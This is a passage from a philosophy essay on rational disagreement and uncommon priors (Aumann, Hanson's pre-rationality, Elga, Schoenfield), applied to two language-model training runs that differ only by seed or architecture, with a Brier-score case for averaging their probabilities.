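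Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. Suppose that four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are equally likely, and that the claim is true in *a* and *d*. The first person learns that the state is *a* or *b*, and the second learns that it is *a*, *b* or *c*. Their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, and each can work out the other's. The second person can't rule out *c*, though, and in that state the first person would know only that the state was *c* or *d*, so couldn't tell whether the second person's probability was 1/3 or 1. The probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and they can remain different.

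The assumption of a common prior is controversial. Aumann credits its defence to John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people who had always received exactly the same information would have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann accepts that people who respect each other often disagree, which might count against this view, but he doesn't regard such cases as conclusive because these people may still suspect each other of systematic bias in working out their posteriors.

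### Hanson's condition on priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks whether people can rationally have different priors once they consider where the priors came from. He imagines an earlier version of each person who doesn't yet know which prior they will have. This earlier self has a *pre-prior*, which covers both events in the world and the assignment of priors to people. Hanson's condition, called pre-rationality, requires the two to fit together:

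q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E)

Here q is a person's pre-prior, p is the prior the person received, and E is any event. The condition treats receiving a prior like learning a piece of information. It doesn't require different people to have the same pre-prior.

Suppose a gene for optimism would lead someone to give an event a prior probability of 0.7, and a gene for pessimism would lead them to give it 0.4. Pre-rationality then requires the event to have probability 0.7 given that the person inherited optimism and 0.4 given that they inherited pessimism. But if the genes are unrelated to the event, its probability should be the same in both cases, so someone who accepts that they are unrelated can't satisfy pre-rationality with either prior.

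The same reasoning applies to two people who could have received each other's priors. If an event is just as likely when their priors are exchanged, pre-rationality requires both priors to give it the same probability. Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who share all their data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To disagree and still be pre-rational, each must believe that their own prior was more likely to arise if it was correct, and that the other's prior is related to the truth only to the extent that it varies with their own. Ordinary genetic inheritance doesn't support this belief, because it works the same way for both people.

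Hanson's conclusion conflicts with Elga's. Elga allows the treated twin to keep her belief in God, but pre-rationality would not let the coin toss affect her prior, because the toss was unrelated to whether God exists. A permissivist could reject pre-rationality because it requires assessing a prior from an imagined position that no one has occupied. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on Hanson's paper, calls his argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

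### Two runs that differ only by seed

None of these papers discusses language models, so applying their arguments to training runs goes beyond their claims. Runs are a cleaner test than people in one respect, because Goldman's point that people rarely share all their evidence hardly applies to two runs trained on the same documents. The order and packing of the documents differ between runs, but those differences are not evidence about who wrote a book.

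The runs have no private information to exchange, so the process in Aumann's coin example can't make their probabilities agree. His discussion leaves two other explanations: a gap between 0.9 and 0.6 could come from different priors or from errors in calculating the posterior. The runs share a prior because only the seed differs, so the gap looks more like a computational error, or the result of reporting a single random draw instead of the full posterior.

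Elga's distinction is harder to apply, but *Same Standards* is the better description. Both runs have the same training objective, and they would give the same probabilities if they reached its minimum. They fall short of it in different ways, and the seed's effect on the probabilities is a reason to trust both less. Schoenfield's broad definition of standards would make this a case of *Different Standards*, because the complete training procedure, including the seed, is a function from a corpus to probabilities. But that definition could make almost any error a standard, including the faulty arithmetic of a pilot short of oxygen.

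Hanson's pre-rationality condition gives the same result more directly, because a developer can swap the seeds. If the run that gave 0.9 had started with the other seed, it would have given 0.6, and the claim would have been just as likely to be true. Anyone who accepts this and pre-rationality can't let their probability for the claim depend on which seed produced the model.

If one run's loss jumped during training and its test scores fell, as happened to two of the PolyPythias, there is good reason to prefer another run. That reason is the run's poor performance, since the seed number alone is not evidence about accuracy.

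### Whether to pool the two numbers

Rejecting the seed as a reason doesn't settle which number to use. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, that people should give an epistemic peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. Two runs of the same recipe with similar test scores are close to being peers, and weighting them equally in an arithmetic average gives a probability of 0.75.

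The Brier score provides an argument for averaging that doesn't depend on this view. If the claim is true, the penalties for 0.9 and 0.6 are 0.01 and 0.16, an average of 0.085, while the penalty for 0.75 is 0.0625. If the claim is false, the runs' penalties average 0.585 and the penalty for 0.75 is 0.5625. In both cases, using 0.75 instead of picking a run at random lowers the expected penalty by 0.0225.

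Someone who already trusted the 0.9 wouldn't accept this argument, because by their own estimate, using 0.75 raises the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.1125. Pooling therefore makes sense only for someone with no special reason to trust one run over the other, which is normally the case for a user comparing two seeds.

Pooling doesn't show what the evidence supports. With equal weights, arithmetic pooling gives 0.75 and geometric pooling gives 0.79, and a third run would probably change either result.

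A user with only one run may have little basis for correcting its probability, because they know that another seed would have given a different number but often not whether it would have been higher or lower. This is consistent with Vavova's principle, under which people should revise only as far as they can.

### Different architectures

The philosophical question is more serious when two models differ in architecture, because they then have different priors. Their disagreement resembles one that Vavova describes, between a person who values explanatory power above simplicity and one who ranks them the other way round. A permissivist could accept that two such models should give different probabilities from the same data, while a defender of uniqueness would say that at most one of them gives the right probability.

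The origin of an architecture is also less clearly irrelevant than that of a seed. Developers choose architectures partly because similar ones predicted text well, so the choice is somewhat related to accuracy. If one architecture had also done better on questions like the disputed one, that would be a reason to prefer its probability. But predicting ordinary text well may be only weak evidence of accuracy on a rare or contested question. And if the developers had tossed a coin to choose between two equally good architectures, Hanson's argument about exchanged priors would apply here too.

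Suppose two architectures predict new text equally well but still assign different probabilities to a claim after averaging over many runs. New evidence about the claim, or the outcomes of similar questions, might resolve the difference. Until then, uniqueness implies that at most one of the probabilities is rational, while permissivism allows that both may be.

### Whether a model has credences

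These questions may be irrelevant to a model that has no credences. A base model's probability of 0.6 for "yes" is primarily an estimate of how a document continues. The norms discussed here would then apply to a claim about the next word rather than about the world. *Are language models rational?* concludes that coherence norms apply to some models, but this would not settle whether the defence that permissivists offer for people also works for models.

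That defence requires beliefs about how to reason, as well as probabilities. Schoenfield's thinkers believe their standards lead towards the truth, and Elga says that having standards means having beliefs about which ways of reasoning are proper and which are not. The pretraining loss doesn't require a model to have such beliefs. A model without them can't have a reason to keep its probability, and it can't be irrational for failing to change it.

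The person using the model does have beliefs, and can treat the two outputs like the readings of two thermometers. Elga accepts that people may sometimes keep a final judgement they know was shaped by a coin toss, but he thinks they should treat perceptual appearances as inputs and correct them when there is evidence that they mislead. A model's output is also an input for its user. Someone who learns that changing the seed moved the output from 0.6 to 0.9 can't reasonably assume that their seed gave the more accurate probability.

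Permissivists and defenders of uniqueness can both accept this advice, because it concerns how to use an instrument whose readings vary. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views their dispute is close to merely verbal. They could still disagree about two users who had the same outputs and other evidence but settled on 0.75 and 0.79. Uniqueness implies that at least one user has the wrong credence, while permissivism allows both to be rational.
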